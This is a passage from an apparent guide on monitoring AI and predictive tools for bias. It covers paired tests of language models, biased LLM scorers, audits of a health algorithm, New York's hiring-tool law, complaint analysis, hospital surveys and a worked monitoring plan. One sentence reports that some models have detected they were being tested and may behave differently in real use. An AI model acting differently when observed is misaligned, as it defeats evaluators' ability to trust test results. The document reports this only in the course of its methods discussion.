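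A team can remove names and affiliations before the model reads a paper, but the model may still recognize who wrote it. In a test by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training data, so they also had to alter the titles and abstracts.

There is less evidence on screening participants. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) notes a lack of bias analyses for models that match patients to trials. In a related test, Young and Matthews gave the same pain cases to 24 combinations of models and settings, varying the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten, but the first of their two studies, which tested four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage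 points in decisions on strong painkillers. The choice of model and settings made much more difference. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the combination, so a team can't rely on someone else's test of a similar setup.

### Bias in summaries

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real care notes on 617 older people in London and a version of each with the gender swapped. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Google's Gemma described men's conditions more directly than women's. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". Care managers allocate help by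 need, so such wording could affect who receives it, although Rickman did not test this.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested language models on summarizing life-story interviews. The open models were less likely to identify self-awareness as a value for Black men, and larger models did not necessarily do better. Psychologists who read the summaries noticed problems consistent with the automatic measurements.

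### Why the studies disagree

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender reported bias. Yang and colleagues give one reason to doubt such a high share. They repeated a published test of medical advice with two models. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, question and type of edit, the answers changed more than they did between repeated runs. But 12 of those 14 changes were indistinguishable from the effects of harmless rewording, as were all the effects of gender.

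Their method can find bias. When they changed a biography from male to female, a model became slightly less likely to identify the person as a professor than as a nurse, an effect clearly distinct from the effect of rewording. But in the medical test they measured how much answers changed, not in which direction, so their measure would have missed the 7-point gap in the trial team's example. They also used only 100 cases, and a rewording that accidentally alters the meaning makes real bias harder to detect. Their results are a good reason to add a control, but they don't show that medical models are free of gender bias.

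### Scoring by another language model

Running both versions of 200 records five times produces 2,000 summaries. Few teams can read them all, so many will be tempted to have another language model score them, but that model may be biased too. Törnberg's results show that a scorer could rate one dialect as angrier even if the system under test treated both alike.

Rickman checked three automatic scorers of positive and negative tone on the original notes before using them on the summaries. One gave different scores to notes that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09). Both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, partly because those summaries mentioned fewer health problems. A better measure would have been the share of diagnoses in the notes that also appeared in the summary.

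*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that several gaps were larger when a model scored both dialects together than when it scored each alone. A team should therefore keep the scoring format, instructions and scoring model the same across tests, and rescore the saved outputs if any of them changes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also suggests that a model should not score comparisons between itself and a competitor.

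Refusals need their own category in test results. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), telling a model to act as an unbiased analyst cut the gap between dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 points, as scored by another model on a ten-point scale, but the model also began refusing some tasks. A research team might count that as a failure, especially if refusals were more common for one group.

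Human scores are the main check on an automatic scorer. People should score a random sample from each group, with names and pronouns hidden where possible, and the team should compare the scorer's errors by group. If people judge 80 of 100 summaries acceptable in each group, but the scorer accepts 80 in one group and 72 in the other, the 8-point gap comes from the scorer rather than the summaries.

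Only large problems of this kind show up in small samples. If the scorer is wrong about 20% of the time, the difference in error rates between two groups of 100 must reach about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Törnberg warns that the usual comparison with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such bias. Testing the scorer on paired texts, as Rickman did, is more sensitive and needs no human labels.

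### Artificial inputs and real use

The main objection to paired tests is that real people differ in more than a name. If one group's records are shorter or its interviews noisier, a test that gives both groups the same text will miss the resulting gap. The method also doesn't fit some cases. Rickman left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts because swapping the gender would have changed the situation. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

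Researchers can't easily tell from real outputs what caused a gap between groups. If summaries for one group leave out more diagnoses, the model may be at fault, or that group may have longer and more complicated notes. A paired test holds the notes constant. It can also run before anyone is affected, and it needs no group labels for real people. But it isolates the cause only roughly, because the names it varies can suggest class or age as well as ethnicity.

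Sampling real outputs covers much of what the paired test misses. For transcription, a researcher could listen to one minute from each of 30 randomly chosen speakers per group and count the errors. If error rates typically vary by 6 points between speakers in the same group, the margin of error on the gap between groups is about plus or minus 3 points. A sample this size could detect a gap like Qwen's but not one like Whisper's. Thirty minutes from a single speaker would be much less useful, because that person's accent or microphone could explain the result.

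If the real outputs show a gap and the paired test doesn't, the team should look first at the inputs, such as poor recordings or incomplete records. If only the paired test shows a gap, the real sample may be too small, or the cue may be rare in practice. When the team finds a serious error in real use, it can turn that case into a new test pair. It should report results for the new pairs separately from the original set, or a change in the test could look like a change in the model.

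## Outside audits and reports from affected people

A team that monitors its own system measures the gaps it already suspects. Outsiders may look for different ones, which is how they found the best-known case of bias in a medical algorithm.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm at one large academic hospital, using risk scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

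The hospital automatically considered patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared. In the simulation, the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

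The algorithm did not use race. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had less access to care.

Monitoring the algorithm's accuracy at predicting cost would have missed this. Average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. A team comparing these figures would have seen differences of 3% to 4% and probably concluded that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. It could have repeated the check every month with the same result. The hospital's cost records were accurate, unlike the biased outcome records described earlier, but they did not measure need.

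The hospital already had the diagnoses and could have found the gap by comparing chronic conditions among patients with similar scores. This check is imperfect because people who see doctors less often have fewer conditions on record, but laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, showed the same pattern.

The manufacturer then confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A version that predicted both health and cost cut that excess by 84%. The audit led to a workable correction but appeared four years after the last patient records it used.

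### New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools

Obermeyer and colleagues chose to do their study, and a different hospital might have refused them the data. New York City, by contrast, requires audits of some hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

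In its final rule, DCWP (2023) tells auditors to compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median. Here is an invented example with two ethnic groups.

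| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Group A women | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Group B men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Group B women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 41.7% of men and 46.7% of women, a ratio of 0.89. It selects 45% of group A and 40% of group B, also a ratio of 0.89. Both ratios would satisfy the four-fifths rule, and the much lower selection rate for group B women appears only when sex and ethnicity are combined.

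But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The ratio would also be 0.60 if the tool had selected 3 of 10 group B women, but that would be much weaker evidence. According to JD Supra, auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample (24 people in this example), but they must explain why and still report the group's numbers. That seems a sensible compromise, because readers can see that the group exists and how little data there is on it.

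The calculation also doesn't cover age, so it would not have revealed the missing over-55s in Barcelona. It uses only selection rates, so it can't show whether a tool rejects qualified people from one group more often than qualified people from another. Auditors may pool data from several employers under certain conditions, and the pymetrics records showed that pooled figures can pass while individual jobs fail. The deadline for the next audit depends on the date of the last one, so a gap that opens just after an audit could go unmeasured for a year.

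### Whether anyone enforces the law

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits, which is the source of the 5% figure given earlier. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

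In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved such things as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Some of the potential violations may have been at the same company. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had posted bias audits, so the findings reveal little about employers that had posted none.

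The comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. In testimony on a city bill, DCWP had said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and would keep to an "education-first approach". Because so few test calls got through, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

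DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track complaints properly and consult the city's technology office when reviewing audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

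Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A city council bill from May 2026 would add an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal, according to Hoodline (2026). These are signs of capacity and intent to enforce, but they don't yet show that more employers comply. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, which could add up quickly for an employer that expected an inspection.

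### Four reports on one lender

An auditor who returns can check what happened after the last report. In 2020, an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, ran a paired test of loan prices at Upstart, a US company whose models assess loan applications. A hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to an arrangement of this kind, with the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor.

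The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024 under the title *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. It used estimates of applicants' race and found that the model approved a smaller share of Black applicants than of White applicants. It then searched for an alternative model that would narrow the gap without losing much accuracy. By the last report, the firm and Upstart had reached an impasse over how to judge whether a slightly less accurate model was still good enough for the business.

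Three years of access therefore yielded a measurement of the gap and a possible remedy, but the two sides did not agree on a change. A single audit would probably have found only the gap. The dispute might have been easier to settle if both sides had written down at the start how much accuracy they would give up for a given reduction in the gap.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

A lender can retrain its model before an auditor has finished with the old one. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) note that full audits can take several months, so they ask what an audit can guarantee if the owner changes the model in the meantime.

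An earlier approach required the owner to keep the model's decisions unchanged for the people the auditor had checked. If the auditor checked enough people to make the audit reliable, this rule would in effect stop the owner from changing the model at all. Ajarra and Basu instead have the owner declare which kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor receives a random sample of people with the current model's decisions, estimates the gap in selection rates, and looks for models of those kinds with the same gap. In the stricter version of the audit, the auditor identifies all such models, and the owner may switch to any of them.

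For a list of M candidate models, the number of people needed to find one suitable model grows in proportion to:

(18/ε²) × log(8M/δ)

Here ε is the allowed error in the gap and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With an error of 10 points, a 5% chance and 100 candidates, the expression gives about 17,400 people. This figure is only a rough guide to scale, because the theory leaves out a constant factor. Estimating the gap of one known model to within 10 points takes roughly 190 people per group, so allowing for future changes could require a much larger sample. Increasing the list from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the number of people by only about half.

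Most real models have adjustable settings, so no finite list covers every version. For these models, Ajarra and Basu measure how many different ways a type of model can treat the two groups. For example, a straight-line rule can divide three people into selected and rejected in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the groups. An auditor needs to sample fewer people when there are fewer distinct patterns. No sample is large enough if a type of model can produce any pattern on any number of people.

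In experiments on criminal justice and student records, they replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 records, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points for the criminal justice data and 0.8 points for the student data. These results seem to conflict with their statement that errors stayed below a tolerance of 0.5 points.

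The guarantee is also narrow, since it preserves the audited gap even if that gap was large and applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If a lender starts serving a new region, for example, the gap can change under an approved model. Two models with the same gap in selection rates can also have different gaps in sensitivity. A research team could still use the basic idea by asking a vendor for each new version before release and running it on a fixed set of recent records.

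### Finding a pattern in complaints

People who use a system or are rejected by it can draw attention to a group that no audit or monitoring plan listed. But one complaint rarely shows whether the problem is part of a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have had limited impact because they handle each incident separately and never analyze the reports together.

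In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If patients who need an interpreter are 15% of a hospital's patients but file 30% of the complaints about its model, they are over-represented twofold. The team needs only the overall make-up of its patients, so it doesn't have to collect group labels for those who don't complain.

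The test checks whether any group's factor exceeds a limit set in advance. One version uses the always-valid betting method described earlier, so the team can check after every report. The team can also test every combination of recorded traits at once by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among them. Testing more groups delays detection, but the delay grows more slowly than the number of groups. In the interpreter example, detecting that the group's share of complaints is above 15% takes about 42 reports if the team tests only that group at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 75 if it tests ten groups. At five complaints a month, that takes about eight months for one group and 15 months for ten.

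Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database that accepts them from patients, doctors and manufacturers. The researchers compared 29 groups by age and sex, using official vaccination figures to set each group's expected share. With a limit of two and a total false-alarm rate of 10%, the betting test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Studies confirming that young men were the most affected were published later.

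This result is promising, but the case was favorable because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. Somebody in early 2021 would first have needed a reason to suspect it, perhaps from doctors' case reports. The database also had no information on race or ethnicity, so the test could not have found an ethnic gap. A complaint form needs to ask about the traits the team wants to compare, and a box for comments may reveal traits the team didn't think of.

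Their other example used 2019 mortgage records from three large US lenders, covering about 183,000 applicants in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused a mortgage despite having a healthy level of debt. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm.

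| Who complains | Limit of 1.2 | Limit of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly refused applicants with healthy debts | 638 | 16,425 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly refused applicants with the worst debts | 403 | 4,629 |

With the limit at 1.2, the first group the test identified was on average 65% to 70% more likely than applicants overall to suffer the harm. The test was therefore finding real problems, even when many complaints came from people with poor finances. Those complaints also made the alarm come sooner, so a quick alarm does not necessarily mean more serious harm. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low limit and raising it, which their method allows without further correction.

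### When groups report at different rates

A group may file more complaints because the system treats it worse or because its members complain more readily. The two effects multiply:

over-representation = relative risk of harm × relative reporting rate

A group's relative reporting rate is its number of reports per harmful incident, divided by the average for everyone. If a team can assume that this rate is at most 1.25 for any group, then a group over-represented in reports by a factor of 1.75 is harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75/1.25).

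This assumption is hard to check from the reports alone. In the mortgage simulation, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per real harm as the average, even when every refused applicant complained. This happened because its members were refused more often for reasons that didn't count as the harm being measured, not because they were more inclined to complain.

Under-reporting is worse, because the adjustment protects only against false alarms. If a group suffers harm twice as often as average but reports it half as readily, its over-representation is 2 × 0.5, or 1. The test would not identify that group, however many reports arrived. Patients who don't speak the language of the complaint form, or who fear losing their care, could easily be in this position. A team can roughly estimate under-reporting by phoning a random sample from each group and asking whether anything went wrong and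 whether they reported it.

People also can't report harms they don't know about. A borrower knows when a loan is refused, but a patient whom the hospital's model fails to flag has no reason to expect a call from a nurse. The Black patients whom the cost-based algorithm passed over may never have heard of the program. Complaints therefore work better for detecting loan refusals, garbled transcripts and wrong accusations than for detecting missed offers of help.

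### How the methods compare

| | Outside audit | Reports from affected people | Internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the owner shares, or what outsiders can test for themselves | What people notice and choose to report | All outputs, and any outcomes the team collects |
| Independence | High, unless the owner chooses the auditor or controls publication | High at the source, lower if only the owner reads the reports | Low |
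| Speed | Usually months or years | Days for one complaint, months for a pattern | As fast as outcomes arrive |
| Cost | High each time | Low to collect, more to read and analyze | Higher to set up, low to repeat |
| Likely blind spot | Changes after the audit | Harms that people can't see | A wrong choice of groups or outcome |

Internal monitoring detects change better than outside audits or reports from affected people, but not all the available software tracks bias over time. Narla notes that two widely used free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, produce a report for a single point in time, while Amazon sells a service that recalculates bias measures on a schedule and sends alerts. A team without that service can run a free toolkit every quarter and save the results, but it has to set the baseline and alert threshold and handle the follow-up itself.

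An audit is worth its higher cost mainly when the auditor questions the choices on which monitoring is based. Comparing the hospital's cost predictions with patients' health changed the conclusion, whereas even an independent auditor would have added nothing by recalculating them. A research team that can pay for only a few days of an outsider's time should therefore ask them to examine the chosen outcome, the list of groups and a sample of raw records before checking any arithmetic.

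Complaints are easy to collect, but they are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. Any team could easily run a check like the New York test calls by submitting a few test complaints through its own form or phone line and seeing where they end up.

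## Surveys: who monitors for bias and what stops the rest

The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology. In 2023 it began asking about machine learning and other predictive models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes answers for 2023 and 2024 from 2,562 general hospitals, about three-quarters of which used such models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) separately analyzes the 2024 answers. The table shows how many hospitals with predictive models reported each practice, generally for most or all of their models.

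| | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Checked for bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | Not reported | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The last two columns come from the same survey, so the differences of 4 to 5 percentage points probably reflect which hospitals each team included and how it treated missing answers. Given these differences, the 2024 bias figure can't be stated much more precisely than "a little over half."

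Neither analysis shows how many hospitals monitor for bias. The AHA asked about bias checks and monitoring separately, so a hospital could check for bias once before launch, monitor only overall accuracy afterwards, and report both. In the analysis by Everson and colleagues, 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three things for most or all of their models. The share that both checked for bias and monitored is therefore between 46.7% and 52.9%, but the share that monitored for bias could be much lower.

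These percentages also leave out the 23.7% of hospitals that had no predictive models. About 40% of all hospitals checked most or all of their models for bias.

### Who answered

The survey is voluntary, and in 2024 only 2,253 of 4,376 hospitals (51.5%) responded. Hospitals that didn't respond were more often small, rural and outside hospital systems, which are groups of hospitals under common ownership or management. Both research teams corrected for this by estimating each hospital's chance of responding from traits such as its size and location, then giving its answers this weight:

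weight = 1 / estimated chance of responding

After weighting, a hospital that had a 25% chance of responding counts as four hospitals, and one that had a 50% chance counts as two. Weighting raised independent hospitals' share of those that answered the AI questions in 2024 from 23% to 31%.

Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. Of two similar rural hospitals, the one with an enthusiastic data manager may be more likely both to fill in the survey and to check its models. If 35% of the hospitals that didn't respond checked for bias, for example, the true figure for 2024 would be about 44% instead of 52.9%.

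The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also uncertain. The 4,055 responses came from 2,562 hospitals, so about 1,500 hospitals answered in both years and almost 1,100 in only one. Some of the increase may come from a change in which hospitals answered. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models also rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. Either hospitals had acquired models they knew little about, or less knowledgeable people were answering the survey, and both explanations weaken confidence in the answers about bias.

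### Why a reported check may be slight

Everson and colleagues report that the AHA asked hospitals what proportion of their models had been evaluated for bias using data from the hospital or its health system. They mention no requirement about which groups to compare, what measure to use or how many patients to include. Comparing a model's accuracy for men and women once, on a few hundred records, could therefore count as much as UC Davis Health's far more thorough evaluation.

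Because checks on data from the whole system count, a system of 20 hospitals could run one check on pooled records and all 20 could report it. About 69% of hospitals belong to a system. A pooled check can miss a gap between patient groups at one hospital.

The chief information officer usually answers the survey, and may not know what the clinical teams have done. Huang and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember or want to make their hospital look good, and suggest that future studies check the answers against objective measures.

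The figures can also understate how much hospitals check for bias, because a hospital that checked only the four riskiest of its ten models is counted with those that checked none. The remaining 47.1% of hospitals with predictive models in the 2024 analysis may therefore include some that check part of their models.

### Size, location and resources

Medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to report checking accuracy and bias on their own data, according to *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance*, an article about a government analysis of the AHA surveys. *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an earlier analysis of the 2023 answers, names higher operating margins and in-house model development as other factors.

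Everson and colleagues give detailed figures by type of hospital for the use of generative AI (which produces text or images), but not for bias checks.

| Hospitals | Used generative AI in 2024 | Had no plans to within a year, or didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| 400 beds or more | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Rural | 25.4% | 56.4% |
| Urban | 35.5% | 35.6% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 68.8% |
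| In a hospital system | 38.5% | 32.4% |
| Top fifth by operating margin | 34.9% | 26.3% |
| Other hospitals | 30.7% | 48.2% |

Hospital size, location and independence made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors, including experience with predictive models and the electronic records vendor. The vendor mattered much more. Customers of Epic, the market leader, were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to use generative AI or plan to within a year. For hospitals in the top fifth by operating margin, the difference was only 5 points.

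Among hospitals with predictive models, those planning to start using generative AI within a year were the most likely to have checked most or all of those models for bias. Calculated from the published percentages, the shares were about 68% for these hospitals, 56% for those already using generative AI and 35% for the rest. The checks covered only predictive models, so they don't show whether anyone tested the generative AI tools. The hospitals answered between April and September 2024, and Everson and colleagues expected more than half of them to be using generative AI by the end of 2025.

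### How a review misreports the surveys

The review of hospital AI governance by Conteh and colleagues makes several mistakes in repeating survey results. For example, it cites an article by Huang and colleagues for the claim that most hospitals that monitored their models in 2024 lacked continuous drift detection, but that article gives no figure for drift detection.

It also claims that 61% of hospitals assessed accuracy but not bias. In the 2023 analysis that Becker's Hospital Review summarizes, 61% of hospitals with predictive models assessed accuracy and 44% assessed bias. The same hospital could be counted in both figures, so the share that assessed accuracy but not bias is between 17% and 56%. Elsewhere the review calls 47.4% a majority. These errors all make hospitals look less careful than they reported being.

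### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues begin their case for formal testing by stating that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after launch. They cite a 2024 review of public summaries for 692 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 1995 to 2023. Of those summaries, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after sales began. Dolin and colleagues changed the figure's meaning slightly by describing these studies as plans.

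The 9% figure comes from device summaries, which may not reflect what manufacturers do. A manufacturer could monitor its device without mentioning this in the summary, or mention a study that never compares groups. More than three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, and some dated from the 1990s. The figure therefore doesn't contradict the finding that 58.1% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated or monitored them after launch, and it doesn't measure how many research teams monitor for bias.

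It is also hard to tell whether things have improved since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan, which covers future updates. The earlier 9% figure is for a different item, so the two figures don't show a trend.

The summaries are better evidence of how little buyers can learn. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the summaries for 95.5% of devices gave no demographic information about the test patients, and those for 91.3% gave no bias assessment. The review behind the 9% figure covered nearly the same devices but found demographic information missing for only 77.9%, so the result depends heavily on what reviewers count. Among devices authorized in 2024, 15.5% of summaries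 included race or ethnicity. A hospital buying one of the other devices could not tell from the summary whether the manufacturer had tested it on patients like the hospital's own.

### Research teams and other countries

The AHA surveys cover US hospitals as organizations, so they can't show how many university groups monitor for bias. A hospital's information officer also may not know about a model that a researcher there is testing on a single ward.

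The surveys also don't cover other countries. The evidence described earlier for those countries comes from individual cases, such as the unchecked welfare models in Rotterdam and France. These cases show that public bodies can neglect the problem, but not how many do.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

For the NIST study, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal employees, another for 26 outside experts and the third for 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216 people, but the study reports more than 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme, along with extracts from 87 papers.

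This method is good for finding obstacles but not for ranking them, because the participants were not a random sample and the study doesn't count how many of them raised each obstacle. The study also focuses on generative AI. About 84 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, but they could choose several roles, and some may study AI monitoring without running a system themselves.

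Participants said that comprehensive monitoring was expensive, especially when a person had to review outputs, and that some organizations might avoid it for that reason. The study gives no cost figures, so a team can't use it to set a budget. Participants also found it hard to hire experts or train existing staff. One warned that an organization without enough expertise could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", which is worse than knowing that it isn't monitoring.

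Others didn't know what to measure, which tools to trust or what to do after finding an anomaly. The study describes a general lack of standards, as do some of the papers it reviewed. One participant objected to the paperwork, saying that an organization could take months to approve even a study exempt from the full rules on human subjects. By then, a vendor may have replaced the model.

Another problem was that participants who used other companies' applications couldn't see what those companies did with their data, and much of the relevant information was proprietary. Vendors may also see little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Some organizations don't know which AI tools their staff use, because people use personal accounts.

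The study sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. None of the names mentions bias, though one participant asked how to tell whether some groups were suffering disproportionate harm, which the study puts under large-scale impacts. Bias could also fit under functionality, if a system works for only some groups, or under compliance, if it breaks discrimination law. A team that used the six names as a checklist could therefore complete it without comparing any groups.

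### What money would and would not fix

Cost may not be the main obstacle everywhere. In 2024, 70.7% of hospitals with predictive models checked most or all of them for accuracy and 56.9% for bias, so at least 13.8% checked more widely for accuracy than for bias. Those hospitals had already done the expensive part, obtaining outcomes and comparing them with predictions. Repeating the calculation for men and women, or for each age band, would usually take little extra work. They may have lacked labels for other groups, had too few patients in some groups, or not thought of bias checks as part of monitoring.

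The table sorts the obstacles by how far a larger budget would help a single team.

| Obstacle | Would more money remove it? |
|---|---|
| Too little staff time or statistical skill | Mostly, if the team can find qualified people |
| Missing outcome labels | Partly. Staff could read more records, but they can't see what would have happened without treatment |
| Missing group labels | Partly. The team could ask more people, but some will decline and the law may limit what it can hold |
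| Small groups | Only by adding sites, since one site can't buy more patients |
| No agreed standards | No, though an expert could help the team choose its own limits |
| Slow approval | Very little |
| Closed vendor systems | Only if the vendor is willing to sell access |

A hospital can monitor a closed model without seeing inside it if it can export the model's scores and compare them with outcomes for each group. But it may not be able to find the cause of a gap in performance between groups, retrain the model or learn that an update is coming. If the vendor won't let the hospital export the scores, the hospital can't measure these gaps at all.

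This dependence is common. Everson and colleagues found that 78.2% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from their electronic records vendor, and that three vendors served about 88% of all hospitals. Those three companies could therefore check for bias across far more patients than any one hospital could. They could also combine results from many hospitals to measure gaps for groups that are too small at each one.

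## What a small team can monitor, with a worked plan

A small team can monitor a tool usefully if it chooses one measure it has enough data to estimate and follows up alerts by reading records. The trial team from earlier sections, for example, has three people, none of them a statistician. Its AI tool screens 400 patients a month, and a nurse reads only the records the tool selects. All names and figures in the example are invented.

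### The completed plan

Ana Ruiz is the research nurse, Tom Berg manages the data, and Mina Shah is the doctor who leads the trial. They worry about patients who need an interpreter, because those patients' notes are often shorter. The hospital already records who needs an interpreter, so the team doesn't have to collect new group labels. The trial provides interpreters, so needing one is no reason to leave a patient out.

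| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Groups | Patients who need an interpreter (about 60 a month) and all others (about 340) |
| Main measure | The others' selection rate minus the interpreter patients' selection rate |
| Baseline | 1.7 points, from a two-month silent run in which the tool selected 204 of 680 others and 34 of 120 interpreter patients |
| Monthly check | Tom calculates the gap on the last working day of each month. If there are fewer than 40 interpreter patients, he adds the next month's |
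| Sample | Tom picks 24 rejected records at random from each group and mixes them with the selected ones. Ana reads them without knowing which are which, and invites any eligible patients |
| Alert threshold | A gap of 10 points or more in one month |
| After an alert | Within five working days, Ana reads all the interpreter patients' other rejected records from that month, and Tom looks for changes in the tool or the records |
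| Pause | After alerts in two months running, or if an alert month's rejected records include three or more eligible interpreter patients |
| Who can pause the tool | Ana, or Tom if Ana is away. Neither needs Mina's permission |
| During a pause | Ana reads every interpreter patient's record. The tool still screens the others and runs silently on interpreter patients |
| Extra checks | After any software update or known change to the hospital's forms |
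| Log | Date, counts, gap, records read, decision, reason and name, including for months without an alert |
| Every six months | Tom adds up the samples to estimate each group's sensitivity |

The team mainly tracks the selection rate because all 60 interpreter patients count toward it each month, while only the six or so who are eligible count toward sensitivity. A lower selection rate might be justified if fewer interpreter patients are eligible, so after an alert the team reviews cases before deciding whether to pause. Mina doesn't control the pause because she leads the trial and is under pressure to recruit.

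The alert threshold is deliberately low. If the true gap is 2 points, the team will still get an alert in about one month in ten. Because a pause needs more evidence, the team would pause the tool by mistake only about once in three or four years. If the interpreter patients' selection rate fell to 20% and their sensitivity to 70%, the team would pause the tool under these rules after about four months on average.

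### Staff time

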